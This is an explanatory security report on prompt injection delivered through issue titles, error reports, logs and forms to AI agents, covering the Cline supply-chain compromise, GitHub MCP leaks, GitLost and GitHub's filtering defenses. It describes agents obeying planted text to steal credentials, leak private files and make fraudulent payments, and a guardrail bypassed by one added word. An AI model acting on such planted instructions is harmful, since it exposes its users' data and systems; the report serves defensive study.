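The release added only an instruction for npm to install OpenClaw, the personal assistant whose logs Eye Security had tested. Every other file was identical to the previous version, according to Cline's advisory, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (OSV, 2026). The release did not affect the editor extensions. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated the unauthorised one seven minutes later.

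*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), a post for the security company StepSecurity, reports about 4,000 downloads, which is consistent with the package's normal traffic. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) reports 418,545 downloads in the preceding month, or roughly 4,700 every eight hours on average. Some of the 4,000 downloads would have come from automated build systems, so the number of people affected may be lower. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so the instruction worked on real machines.

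Cline rated the incident low in severity. Plate, of the security company Endor Labs, agreed and thought it had "more the character of a prank than a serious attack", because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the release did not start its background service. Likhith considered OpenClaw dangerous to install secretly, because it can run commands and read files, and because attackers could take over older versions through a known vulnerability. Plate's assessment fits this release better, because OpenClaw could do nothing until someone started it, and the release fetched the latest version, which should already have had the fix.

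The low rating reflects what the intruder chose to do, but the same token could have delivered a password-stealing program through the same 4,000 downloads. The credentials for the extension stores were exposed in the same way, and Cline's extension had about five million installations, many of which update automatically. Snyk treats a malicious update to the extension as the outcome Cline narrowly avoided.

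### How firmly the theft is tied to an issue title

Khan's published findings mentioned odd failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February, with a symptom characteristic of a cache-tampering tool that Khan had released earlier. Khan concluded that somebody had tampered with the cache. The triage job was "the most obvious path" in, but at first Khan could not confirm that the intruder had used it.

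The strongest evidence came ten days later in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Michael Bargury searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue. An account with a name resembling GitHub's own automation had opened it on 28 January, with a title containing an instruction for the triage agent to install a package. About five minutes later, the issue was closed under a new title attributing it to user error. The wording closely followed Khan's tests, which had been visible since 2 January in Khan's public copy of the repository. In a later update, quoted in *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, Khan agreed that a different actor had found the test and used it to attack Cline directly and obtain the credentials.

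Bargury expresses high confidence in the whole sequence, from the issue to the release on 17 February, but the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. The archive proves that someone tried the planted title on Cline's real tracker. The package named in the title would have fetched a second program, but its owner had deleted that program and Bargury could not recover it, so its exact behaviour is unknown. The failures in the nightly jobs began three days later and fit the next step of Khan's route. They show tampering but not a successful theft, because the tool causes such failures when it malfunctions.

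Whoever sent the anonymous email claimed to have a working npm credential the day before Cline said it had revoked them all, and one did turn out to still work. The nightly jobs held both credentials mentioned in the email. The npm token may have leaked in some unrelated way, or different people may have opened the issue and published the release. Cline's advisory says only that the token was "compromised". Still, the issue title is by far the most likely starting point, because the attempt on the tracker, the tampering in the cache and the theft of a credential from the jobs that used that cache all happened within two weeks.

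Bargury thinks the intruder was a bug hunter making a point. The same account had tried a different attack on a test repository of the software company New Relic one day earlier, and the February release was harmless. The Hacker News treats the person's identity and aims as unknown, which is safer, because a bug hunter would not normally publish unauthorised software to thousands of strangers.

Khan's disclosure post on 9 February did not cause the theft, since the attack on the tracker came twelve days earlier. Khan's public tests, though, probably gave the intruder the idea, or at least the wording. When the attack came, Cline had already held the private report for almost four weeks. Once it acted, it removed the triage job in half an hour.

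### The tracker's part and the build system's part

For years, strangers could write whatever they liked in the titles of Cline's issues without harming the maintainers who read them. The titles became dangerous on 21 December, when Cline gave them to an agent that could run commands. This part of the compromise, which came from the open write channel, gave a stranger control of one temporary machine and a key for using Claude.

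The remaining steps exploited ordinary mistakes in building and publishing software, which would have been just as useful to an attacker who had got into the triage job another way. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* advises projects to turn off all caching in jobs that publish releases, whether or not they use AI, and separately warns about AI assistants that strangers can trigger, with Cline as the example. According to Snyk, attackers published malicious versions of the Python package Ultralytics in December 2024 after injecting code through a badly configured GitHub job that used no AI agent.

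The attack on New Relic's repository is a still closer comparison, because the same account carried it out. In that attack, the outsider's text was the name of a branch (a line of development in a repository), and a script inserted it into a shell command without cleaning it. A developer can repair that script by making the shell treat the name as plain text. Snyk recommends a similar repair for agents, which is never to insert titles or comments directly into a prompt, and likens the mistake to SQL injection. The comparison only partly holds, because a triage agent has to read the issue, and a title it fetches with a tool enters the model's context just as one in the prompt does.

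Microsoft recommends the Agents Rule of Two, which forbids a job from combining all three elements of Willison's lethal trifecta and treats changing things the same as communicating with the outside. Cline's triage job technically broke this rule because it held one secret, the key for Claude. But a maintainer who cared mainly about the release credentials could have checked the job's permissions, found none of those credentials there, and judged the job safe. Only someone who knew that two jobs with different permissions shared a cache could have found the danger. Hardy's compiler had a similar problem because its statistics file and the billing file happened to share a directory.

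The release of 17 February depended on several of these mistakes, and avoiding any one of them would probably have prevented it. If the nightly jobs had not used caching, an attacker who controlled the triage agent could not have reached the publishing credentials this way. If npm had refused long-lived tokens for Cline's package, the stolen token would have been useless. Cline had already set up trusted publishing, in which npm accepts releases from an approved GitHub job that proves its identity with a short-lived credential. But Plate found that Cline had apparently also left the older token method enabled.

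That leftover method also made the release easy to spot. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged it after 14 minutes because a user account had published it without the usual record of where the package was built. npm does not require that record, so anyone who installed Cline over the next several hours still received the release.

| Weakness | What Cline changed |
|---|---|
| An agent that could run commands read strangers' issues | Removed the agents that handled issues and proposed code changes, on 9 February |
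| Publishing jobs loaded files from the shared cache | Removed caching from those jobs, on 9 February |
| The exposed npm token stayed valid | Revoked the correct token, on 17 February |
| npm accepted a long-lived token | Moved npm publishing to short-lived credentials from GitHub |
| Nobody answered the private report | Promised timely handling of security reports |

Likhith says that all Cline's earlier legitimate releases had used trusted publishing, while Cline says in its advisory that npm publishing "now" uses it. Most likely, Cline made trusted publishing the only method after the incident. Khan had also recommended publishing nightly versions under separate names with their own credentials, so that credentials stolen from the nightly jobs could not be used to publish production releases. Cline did not mention this change in its messages to Khan.

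Removing the triage agent eliminated this attack route, but maintainers had to sort issues themselves again. Cline told Khan that it was working on a safer design for any future agent, with stricter limits on its privileges and its handling of secrets. Khan advised letting a triage agent read files and make a few necessary GitHub requests, but giving it no tools for running commands or changing files. A stranger could still use an issue title to make such an agent mislabel an issue or post a foolish reply, but a maintainer could quickly correct either.

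## GitHub's filters on whose text an agent may read

Cline could remove its triage agent, but GitHub, which hosts Cline's issue tracker, could hardly stop strangers from posting issues on public projects. Instead, it has built the fullest public set of controls on what an agent reads from an open write channel. GitHub is well placed to do this because it knows which account posted each issue and how that account relates to the project, whereas Sentry has no comparable information about who sends it an error report.

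### A public issue and a private repository

On 26 May 2025, the Zurich company Invariant Labs showed the need for such controls by demonstrating an attack through GitHub's official MCP server. In its *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a malicious issue in a public repository led a user's agent to leak data from private ones. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the test user managed one public and one private repository through Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop assistant. The server worked through the user's own account, so the agent could read both.

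In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison reports that the user only had to ask Claude to look at the issues. Claude then followed the planted instructions and opened a pull request, a proposed change to a repository, that exposed the names of the user's private repositories. Willison had worried that people would create the lethal trifecta by combining several MCP servers, but GitHub's server supplied all three elements by itself, as Atlassian's did in Cato's test a month later.

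DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant described the problem as architectural rather than a flaw in the server's code. A developer could stop the attack by checking each action before approving it, but the two researchers suspected that many choose "always allow".

That August, GitHub (2025) began scanning what agents sent to public repositories through its hosted MCP server and blocking any call that contained an exposed credential. The scan makes it harder for a planted instruction to extract a password or key. It would probably not have stopped Invariant's attack, because the name of a private repository doesn't look like a credential.

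### Showing the agent only insiders' text

In December 2025, GitHub added lockdown mode to its MCP server. In this mode, an agent working in a public repository receives only text written by people with push (write) access. GitHub explains that the server returns an error if the agent requests an issue that anyone else wrote. If the agent requests an issue's comments, the server leaves out those by outsiders. Lockdown mode does not affect private repositories. Outsiders can still post in public repositories, and people can still read their posts.

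In the same release, GitHub began removing invisible characters, unsafe HTML and hidden parts of code blocks from issues and pull requests by default. This should help against instructions like those Microsoft found in a part of an issue that GitHub does not display, but it does not stop instructions written in visible text.

Lockdown mode checks whether an author has push access and doesn't judge the text. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, calls content filtering a game of cat and mouse. Attackers can reword an issue to get past a content filter, but rewording it doesn't give them push access. Lockdown mode also keeps out strangers' false claims, which detectors built to recognise instructions tend to miss.

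But push access is a crude test of trust, because someone who has sent a project good fixes for years without getting it counts the same as an account created this morning.

### Five levels of trust

GitHub made finer distinctions in Agentic Workflows, which it has been previewing since February 2026. Maintainers describe a job in ordinary language, and an AI agent carries it out in GitHub Actions. A gateway between the agent and GitHub assigns each item a trust level and removes any below the maintainers' chosen minimum. GitHub calls this integrity filtering.

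The highest level, *merged*, covers changes merged into the project's main branch, whoever wrote them. The *approved* level covers text by the project's owners, members, collaborators and recognised bots, and everything in private repositories. The *unapproved* level covers text by past and first-time contributors. The *none* level covers text by everyone else, including new accounts. The *blocked* level covers accounts that the maintainers have listed by name, and the agent never receives anything from them.

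Suppose that a public project receives an issue reporting that the program crashes when a file name contains an accent. The issue's level is approved if a maintainer wrote it, unapproved if a past contributor did, and none if it came from a new account. Whether the agent receives it depends on the minimum:

| Minimum level | From a maintainer | From a past contributor | From a new account |
|---|---|---|---|
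| Merged | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Approved | Shown | Hidden | Hidden |
| Unapproved | Shown | Shown | Hidden |
| None | Shown | Shown | Shown |

If the minimum is set to `merged`, the agent can't see even the maintainer's issue, because issues can't be merged. GitHub Next suggests this setting for agents that review or rewrite code and don't need to read discussions. Maintainers can't set the minimum to `blocked`, but if they block the past contributor, the agent won't receive that person's issue under any setting.

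Maintainers can also make exceptions for single items. They can choose one label that raises an issue to approved and another that lowers it to none. If a maintainer puts the first label on the new account's crash report, an agent with a minimum of approved will receive it. Maintainers who turn on a further option can do the same with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. By default, GitHub counts only reactions from approved accounts.

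The default minimum is approved in public repositories. Private repositories have no filter unless the maintainers add one.

### A triage bot that cannot read new reports

An agent has to read strangers' issues to triage them, so GitHub's guide to lockdown mode in Agentic Workflows lists issue triage and spam detection among the jobs for which maintainers can safely turn the mode off. For integrity filtering, GitHub recommends a minimum of `unapproved` for triage and `none` for spam detection. It warns maintainers who use `none` for spam detection not to apply the agent's output directly without review.

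Even a minimum level of `unapproved` excludes many of the people a bug tracker is meant for. A user who reports a bug but has never contributed to the project has no recorded relationship with it, so their issue gets the level `none`, even if their account is ten years old.

GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows* is confusing on this point. It recommends a triage workflow called Repo Assist because the workflow reads all incoming issues, including those from untrusted users, so that nothing is "silently ignored". But the guide also gives Repo Assist a minimum of unapproved, which removes issues from people with no earlier connection to the project. A maintainer who relied on the first statement could think the bot was sorting newcomers' reports when it never received them. The gateway logs each item it removes, so the maintainer could discover the mistake by checking the log.

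Labelling strangers' issues by hand before the agent reads them avoids the problem, but reading every issue is much of the work that a triage bot should save. The guide's more useful idea is to give triage and code changes to separate agents, whereas Cline had given one agent the powers for both. The triage agent has a low minimum trust level for the text it reads and may only add labels or comments, while the agents that change code have a higher minimum. A stranger might trick the triage agent into choosing the wrong label but could not directly address the agents that change code.

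### Limits on what the agent can do

GitHub also limits the damage when a planted instruction reaches an agent. *Under the hood* assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it legitimately has. The agent therefore runs in a container, an isolated part of the machine, without GitHub credentials or the key for its language model. Separate programs hold the credentials and key and make requests for the agent. A firewall restricts which internet addresses the agent can contact.

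The agent can read from GitHub but can't write to it directly. Maintainers declare in advance which changes it may propose, such as adding a comment or opening at most three pull requests. GitHub calls these safe outputs. The agent drafts its changes while it runs, and after it finishes, other programs discard any change the maintainers did not declare, enforce the limits on number, remove credentials and unwanted content such as web addresses, and submit what remains. For example, if the maintainers have allowed only labels, these programs discard any pull request that a stranger persuades the agent to draft.

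GitHub says on the product's website that six layers of security "prevent agents from leaking private data", but GitHub Next says that integrity filtering cannot prevent leaks from one repository to another.

### GitLost

On 6 July 2026 Noma Security, which also reported ForcedLeak, described a leak of that kind in Levi's *GitLost*. The agent started work when an issue was assigned to someone. It read the issue's title and body, replied in a public comment, and had permission to read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones. Noma wrote an issue that looked like a follow-up from a sales executive after a customer meeting. Its requests included the contents of a private repository's README, the file that introduces a project. The agent fetched the file and posted it in public.

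Noma tested its own repositories, and the private README contained little more than a title. Noma left the workflow's files public, and MCP Directory's *GitLost* describes them. Several of GitHub's protections were in place during the demonstration: the MCP server was in read-only mode, the workflow's declared permissions covered reading only its own repository, and the only safe output was a comment.

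The agent could read the private repository because the researchers had also given it a personal access token (a credential that a user creates by hand) with access to their private repositories. A workflow can't read other private repositories without an additional credential like this. MCP Directory reports that several developers objected to Noma's account, arguing that the researchers had chosen to give the agent the token and that GitHub was not to blame for the result. One quoted GitHub's advice to give a workflow access to as few repositories as possible.

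MCP Directory replied that a demonstration has to create the conditions it tests, and that many organisations probably find one broad token more convenient than a separate token for each repository. That is plausible, but a test on Noma's own repositories can't show how common broad tokens are. Tenet's research on Sentry was stronger on this point because it found agents at real companies.

The GitLost workflow also had the integrity filter, but it took the minimum level from a variable filled in at run time, so the files do not show what the level was. The default for a public repository is "approved", which should hide a stranger's issue but show one from the repository's owner, and here the owner was Noma. GitLost is therefore weak evidence that a stranger could get past the default filter. It is better evidence about bots that answer the public, because their maintainers have to lower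 the minimum for the bots to work.

A protection that depended on the wording did fail. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the agent refused Noma's planted request but complied once Noma put a single connecting word in front of it. Expert Insights attributes the refusal to GitHub Copilot's guardrails, although the workflow's file names Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. MCP Directory thinks the word got past a separate program that checks the agent's output. Levi writes that the model reframed its answer instead of refusing, which sounds more like a change in the model's own judgement.

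Safe outputs worked as the maintainers had configured them. The workflow allowed the agent to post one comment, and it posted one containing the private file. A scan for credentials would have found none in the comment. MCP Directory concludes that the settings controlled which kind of action the agent could take but not what it could publish through that action.

### The half of the design that would have stopped the leak

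Integrity filtering is part of a larger method called decentralised information flow control, which also tracks secrecy. In the secrecy control that GitHub Next has described, each private repository has a secrecy tag, and an agent must carry that tag to read from it. The agent may then write only to destinations that have every tag it carries (*A* ⊆ *D*, where *A* is the agent's set of secrecy tags and *D* is the destination's).

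In GitLost, *A* would have included the private repository's tag, and *D* would have been empty because anyone could read the public issue. The rule would therefore have blocked the comment, regardless of how the stranger worded the request or how the model interpreted it. GitHub's gateway already tracks the tags but does not yet enforce the rule.

If the rule were enforced as GitHub Next states it, an agent that carries a private repository's tag could not comment on a public issue, even to thank somebody for a report. An organisation that wants its bot to consult private code before answering the public would have to make an exception, or have a person check and post the answer.

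Maintainers can already get much of the benefit by restricting which repositories an agent may read. GitHub's setting for this accepts a single repository, a list, or public repositories only. If maintainers leave it out, the agent may read everything its token can reach. For a leak like GitLost, this default matters more than GitHub's strict default on whose text an agent reads in public projects. *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* quotes Levi on the mismatch that arises when an organisation gives its agent access to many repositories so that it has enough context, and then has it process text from the public.

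GitHub knew about the research before it was published, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). It did not respond to questions from the news site The Register. Noma had proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, but The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub had not added one. When MCP Directory published its account in July, GitHub had not released a code fix or made a public statement.

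On 11 June, less than a month before Noma published, GitHub began letting agentic workflows run on a token that GitHub Actions creates automatically (*Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token*, 2026). Maintainers therefore have less reason to create powerful tokens by hand. They still need an additional credential if the agent has to read other private repositories, and according to GitHub's guide to lockdown mode, a workflow with the mode turned on will fail without one. A maintainer who adds a token to use lockdown mode has to be careful not to give it more access than the workflow needs.

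### When the permission lookup is wrong

Lockdown mode keeps out a stranger's text only if the server correctly determines that the repository is public and that the author lacks push access. Two defects in 2026 affected that step.

Aikido, a security company, describes a defect in which faulty logic and missing checks could make the server get wrong whether an author had push access or a repository was private. Either mistake could let a stranger's text through, the second because lockdown mode doesn't filter private repositories. GitHub fixed the defect in version 1.0.3 of the server.

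The other, CVE-2026-48529, affected servers that several people shared over a network. Such a server caches the results of permission lookups. According to the advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*, the server set up this cache with the first user's credentials and kept using those credentials for everyone.

Suppose Alice connects first, and Bob then asks an agent to read an issue in another repository. The server looks up the repository and its collaborators with Alice's credentials, which may not give access to everything Bob can see. If the result is wrong for Bob, the server may hide a colleague's comment from his agent or pass on a stranger's. It also identifies Bob as Alice when it checks which user is asking. If Alice's token expires, the lookups fail for every user until someone restarts the server.

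OSV's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) dates the entry to 26 June and rates the defect 6.0 out of 10. The defect affected every version from 0.22.0 until GitHub fixed it in 1.1.2. The advisory's test program showed two users receiving the same cache, but did not use this to get planted text to an agent. The defect doesn't explain GitLost, because that workflow ran its own copy of the server with a single token.

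Both defects were ordinary programming errors that GitHub could fix, but a wrong lookup is hard to notice. The agent receives a stranger's comment in the same form as a colleague's, and a user who has turned on lockdown mode has little reason to check who wrote each comment.

Even a correct lookup establishes only what an account may do, not who is using it. In GitHub Next's example, an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and posts malicious comments throughout a repository. The gateway would label all of them approved.

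## What an AI reader changes in the threat model, and which systems are affected

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, what they could do and how it would harm the owner. The threats to error trackers, logs and public forms used to be modest. A stranger could fill them with junk, mislead someone who read the entries, or attack the software that displayed them. The table compares eight attacks in which the reader was an AI agent.

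| Store | Who can write | What text survives | What makes the agent read it | Whose permissions it uses | How the harm gets out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry error reports | Anyone with the project's public key | A whole report, with formatting | A developer asks it to fix open errors | The developer's | A command on the developer's computer | Demonstrated on agents at working companies |
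| Google Cloud logs | Anyone who can send the service a web request | The User-Agent line | A customer asks Gemini about the logs | Gemini's, within the customer's account | A phishing link in the answer | Demonstrated on a mock victim |
| Cloudflare firewall log | Anyone whose request the firewall blocks | The User-Agent line | An analyst asks it to review blocked requests | The agent's access to Cloudflare settings | DNS changes that redirect web and email traffic | Demonstrated in a laboratory |
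| Telemetry read by AIOps agents | Any user of the application | Details of failed requests | An outage that it has to resolve | The agent's own, often an administrator's | A harmful repair | Demonstrated on a benchmark |
| Salesforce lead form | Any visitor | Up to 42,000 characters | An employee asks about the lead | The employee's access to customer records | An image address containing the data | Demonstrated on the researchers' own system |
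| Support tickets in a Supabase database | Any customer of the application | The ticket | A developer asks about the tickets | Full access to the database | A reply that the attacker can read | Demonstrated on the researchers' own system |
| GitHub issues, through GitHub's MCP server | Anyone with a free account | The issue | A user asks about the issues | The user's, including private repositories | A public pull request | Demonstrated on the researchers' own repositories |
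| GitHub issues, in Cline's triage job | Anyone with a free account | The issue's title | Every new issue starts it | The triage job's, then the release jobs' | A shared cache, then a stolen publishing token | Occurred, most likely by this route |

### The conditions they share

All eight attacks needed the same four things. A stranger had to be able to get whole sentences into the store. An agent had to read them during ordinary work, and it had to be able to do something the stranger couldn't. The result had to take effect before anyone recognised the text as a stranger's.

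The planted text can be short. Salesforce's form had room for several thousand words, but an issue title was enough to attack Cline's agent. In six of the eight cases, the attacker had to wait for a person to make an innocent request. Cline's agent ran automatically whenever somebody opened an issue. This made the attack easier to hide, because the planted title only had to stay up until the agent read it.

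An agent can also meet these conditions through a combination of tools. In Tenet's Cloudflare test, the agent read firewall events through one MCP connection and changed settings through another, according to SC Media. Someone who reviewed either connection alone might have found nothing wrong.

Tenet's summary, quoted by SecurityWeek, has two parts, that an agent reads outside data it trusts and that the same agent can act. This covers every row of the table, but it also describes most agents that do useful work, so it gives a company little help in deciding which ones to worry about.

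### Where the lethal trifecta fits, and where it doesn't

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, uses a narrower criterion, which is whether a system combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison counts almost anything that makes a web request as communication, including loading an image or offering a link for the user to click.

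The Salesforce, Supabase and GitHub MCP attacks each combined all three elements of the trifecta, and each would have failed if any one had been missing. The trifecta also explains the kind of fix Salesforce made. Willison lists 17 cases of the same weakness in AI products between April 2023 and June 2025, and says vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route for sending data out. Vendors can't do that for customers who combine tools from several suppliers.

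An attacker can do damage through an agent without stealing data. In the AIOps attack, Pasquini's team got agents to install software with a known security hole. The agents needed no private data and sent nothing to the attacker, and the damage was done once the installation finished. In the Cloudflare test, the agent changed DNS records but didn't send out any data. An agent that runs a planted command can also delete files or stop a service.

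People who plant instructions on web pages ask for this kind of damage more often than for data. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports 157 instructions to run commands, many of them destructive, and only 13 to obtain secrets or a model's hidden instructions.

Willison offered the trifecta as a warning about data theft, and these cases don't refute that warning. But they show that the trifecta is a poor general test of safety, because an agent with no private data and full control of the servers would pass. The Agents Rule of Two comes closer to a general test, since it treats making changes the same as communicating. Neither rule covers an assistant like the one Pandey and Bhujang tested, which had no tools but could still do harm by leaving an attack out of a summary that an analyst relied on.

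### What changes for the owner

Security staff usually treat the integrity of records (whether they are accurate and complete) separately from access control (who may do what). This is reasonable when the readers are human, because a forged record is only a false statement until somebody believes it. Once an agent acts on what it reads, anyone who can write to the store gains some of the agent's permissions. A list of access rights would show only that Sentry's public key lets its holder submit errors, but Tenet used such keys to run a package with developers' own permissions.

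An AI reader also changes a store's value to an attacker, which depends on what the store's most powerful reader can do. That value can increase when a developer connects a new agent or gives an existing one another tool, even if the store itself doesn't change. Companies tend to protect data according to how much its loss or disclosure would harm them, and by that measure a public issue tracker needs hardly any protection, however powerful the agents that read it.

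Often no one company can see the whole system. Barak Sternberg, Tenet's chief executive, told TechSpective that Sentry can't observe what a customer's agent does with a report after it leaves Sentry's servers, and that Anthropic doesn't know enough about a customer's business to secure every conversation. He compares this to the early years of cloud computing, when providers and customers had not yet agreed who was responsible for what. Tenet sells a product to cover what neither company secures, but his description fits how Sentry and Atlassian answered researchers.

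Blocking an attack also gives less protection when the reader is an AI agent. In the Cloudflare test, according to Tenet, "that block is what carries the attack in".

Old records also matter more when an AI agent can read them. Planted text does nothing until an agent reads it, and many stores keep records for months or years. An agent connected to such a store may gain access to everything strangers wrote there before anyone considered how a model would interpret it. This is why Noma advised Salesforce customers to search their existing leads. How much old text an agent reads depends on what triggers it. Cline's triage job ran on new issues, so older titles stayed harmless, whereas Gemini could search a customer's logs to answer a general question. Researchers have not observed an attack through text that predates the agent, since in all eight attacks the agent was in place before the attacker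 wrote anything. The danger from older text is inferred from how agents retrieve records.

### How repeated attempts add up

Submitting another record to most of these stores costs almost nothing, so an attacker can afford to fail many times. If each record succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and at least one succeeds with probability

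1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each planted record has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The attacker's chances pass 50% at the 69th record. To keep the risk over 200 records below 10%, the agent would have to follow the instructions in only about one planted record in 1,900.

Willison similarly says that catching 95% of attacks, as some products claim to do, is "very much a failing grade" in web security. If 5% get through, 14 independent attempts give the attacker a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result in Shah's tests, but if it failed at 2.3%, the upper end of Shah's confidence interval, the same formula gives about a 99% chance that at least one of 200 independent records would succeed.

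Real attempts are seldom independent, though. Suppose an attacker submits 200 copies of one text to a model that always responds to the same text in the same way. If 1% of such texts work, the attacker has a 1% chance of success, compared with 87% for 200 independent attempts. The expected number of successes is *np*, or two, in both cases, but with identical copies either all 200 work or none do. Attackers do reuse text. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the planted instructions in their collection.

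In Canale's simulation of a security team, Gemini 4 accepted an attacker's cover story on the first attempt in 17% of cases. Four independent attempts would have raised that rate to 53%, but it stayed at 17%. For the cheaper flash-lite model, eight attempts raised the rate from 22% to 56%, compared with the 86% expected if the attempts were independent. The attacking model revised its text after every failure, yet in some cases apparently no story it could write would work, perhaps because the other evidence was too clear.

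Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. When Tenet used one AI session to attack another, each refusal revealed wording that the target would accept, so later attempts were more likely to succeed. Outsiders can't normally see an agent's refusals in somebody else's error tracker, but an attacker could already have learned from refusals elsewhere, as Tenet did in its laboratory.

The number *n* is also easy to overstate, because it counts only the records an agent reads. An agent that opens only the latest ten errors gives the attacker at most ten chances, however many reports are waiting. Two hundred unusual reports arriving together might also attract the owner's attention.

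### Which systems are affected

Researchers have tested far more systems than attackers are known to have exploited.

| Evidence | Stores and the agents that read them |
|---|---|
| Exploited by outsiders | Public GitHub issues read by agents in GitHub Actions, including Cline's |
| Demonstrated on agents at working companies | Sentry error reports (Cursor, Claude Code and Codex) |
| Demonstrated in a laboratory or on researchers' own systems | Google Cloud logs (Gemini Cloud Assist); Cloudflare logs (Cursor and Claude Code); Datadog logs (Claude Code); Grafana (its own AI); Amazon cloud logs (a test agent); Windows event logs (a Microsoft product); application telemetry (AIOps agents); Salesforce leads (Agentforce); SharePoint forms (Copilot Studio); Supabase tickets (Cursor); Jira tickets (through Atlassian's MCP server); GitHub issues (through GitHub's MCP server and in Agentic Workflows)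 |
| Planted text reached the agent, which refused it | OpenClaw's logs |
| Named without a public demonstration | Splunk with a build system; Datadog with Kubernetes; PagerDuty |

In August 2026, Tenet named the combinations involving Splunk, which searches logs, and Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines. The evidence for PagerDuty, which alerts on-call staff, is weaker. Forkast, citing VentureBeat, reported in June that Datadog, PagerDuty and Jira had the same weakness as Sentry. Cato had already demonstrated an attack through Jira tickets, and Tenet demonstrated one on Datadog in August.

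MCP makes it easier to connect an agent to a store, but any other connection that delivers a stranger's text creates the same weakness, so Forkast is too narrow in calling it inherent in MCP. For example, Cline's job inserted issue titles straight into the agent's prompt, and Agentforce read leads from Salesforce's own database.

According to SecurityWeek, Claude Code sent out secrets and cloud credentials in the Datadog test. Tenet's package for the tests on Sentry customers returned only limited metadata. But the Datadog test took place in a laboratory, so it doesn't show how many companies would have lost anything.

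Tenet also found more than 2,700 public Datadog keys, but, like its count of Sentry keys, this includes keys with no agent reading the data. For Cloudflare, Tenet found at least 48 organisations, six of them confirmed Fortune 500 companies, with an MCP setup that might be vulnerable. This count is much smaller but more relevant, because it counts organisations with connected agents.

### Criminal use in 2026

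Most of the evidence on real attackers comes from public web pages. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of the Common Crawl web archive, and added results from two services that scan the internet. After checking the matches, they found 15,387 planted instructions. The sites' own operators wrote 78.4% of them, often to confuse or deter programs that copy pages for AI companies. Another 20.1% were in material that platforms publish for others, such as job advertisements. Only 1.4% were in comments and other contributions from visitors, which are the most similar to an open write channel.

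Few of these instructions were dangerous. Nearly all told the model to drop its task and do something else. The highest success rate in 5,200 trials with 13 models was 8%, for smaller models that received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the success rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Blunt orders succeeded just as rarely in the studies of logs and telemetry.

Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 typical phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions, so they would also have missed a cover story or a false diagnosis that contained none of them. Such texts worked best on operations agents.

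Google scanned several editions of the same archive and reached similar conclusions. It found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results, and notices to keep AI agents away, along with a few crude attempts to steal data or delete files. Instructions it classed as malicious increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the counts, so the increase could amount to a few pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also found both harmless and malicious instructions.

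Two campaigns in the summer of 2026 were clearly criminal. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a fake documentation page for a Python library, found by the security company Zscaler. The page told coding agents they had to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency to fix an error. The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the imitation as the real site.

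Zscaler tested the pages on 26 models, and four made the fraudulent payment. Two others mistook the fake DeBank site for the real one, but only when they had no trusted reference to the real site. Like Tenet's forged Sentry reports, the payment scam gives the agent a plausible reason to act by presenting the action as a step towards fixing an error. Mascellino doesn't report any payments by agents outside Zscaler's tests.

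In July, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reported that criminals had also started selling software that plants instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Calendar invitations come closest to the stores in the table, because a stranger's invitation can enter the calendar before its owner accepts it. None of the advertised tools targeted logs, error reports, sales forms or issue trackers. Proofpoint suggests that criminals have had little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well, and says that most reporting on indirect prompt injection still comes from researchers.

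The only known malicious uses of the stores in the table are the attack on Cline and the other attempts on public repositories that Microsoft and RyotaK reported. All of them involved GitHub, whose public issues are the only records in the table that anyone can read. Michael Bargury could recover the title planted on Cline's tracker because a public archive had kept it. Outsiders can't search a company's Sentry project or sales leads this way, and Google's and Khodayari's scans didn't reach them, so the lack of known attacks on private stores is weak evidence that none have happened. Proofpoint's list is somewhat better evidence of low demand, because sellers would have advertised such tools whether the targets were public or private, but Tenet had published its Sentry research only the month before.

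## What authenticating writers would and would not fix

Tenet needed only a public key to plant error reports in Sentry, and the person who attacked Cline's tracker needed only a free GitHub account. The obvious fix seems to be write authentication, which means checking who is submitting text before the store accepts it. If strangers can't write to a store, agents won't read their text there.

### The case for closing the channel

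The best argument for authenticating writers is that it protects every reader at once. A company that relies on limiting its agents has to know about all of them, whereas a store that rejects text from unauthenticated writers also protects agents its owners don't know about and any connected later. Because the store checks who wrote the text and not how it is worded, it blocks a plausible false diagnosis as reliably as a direct order.

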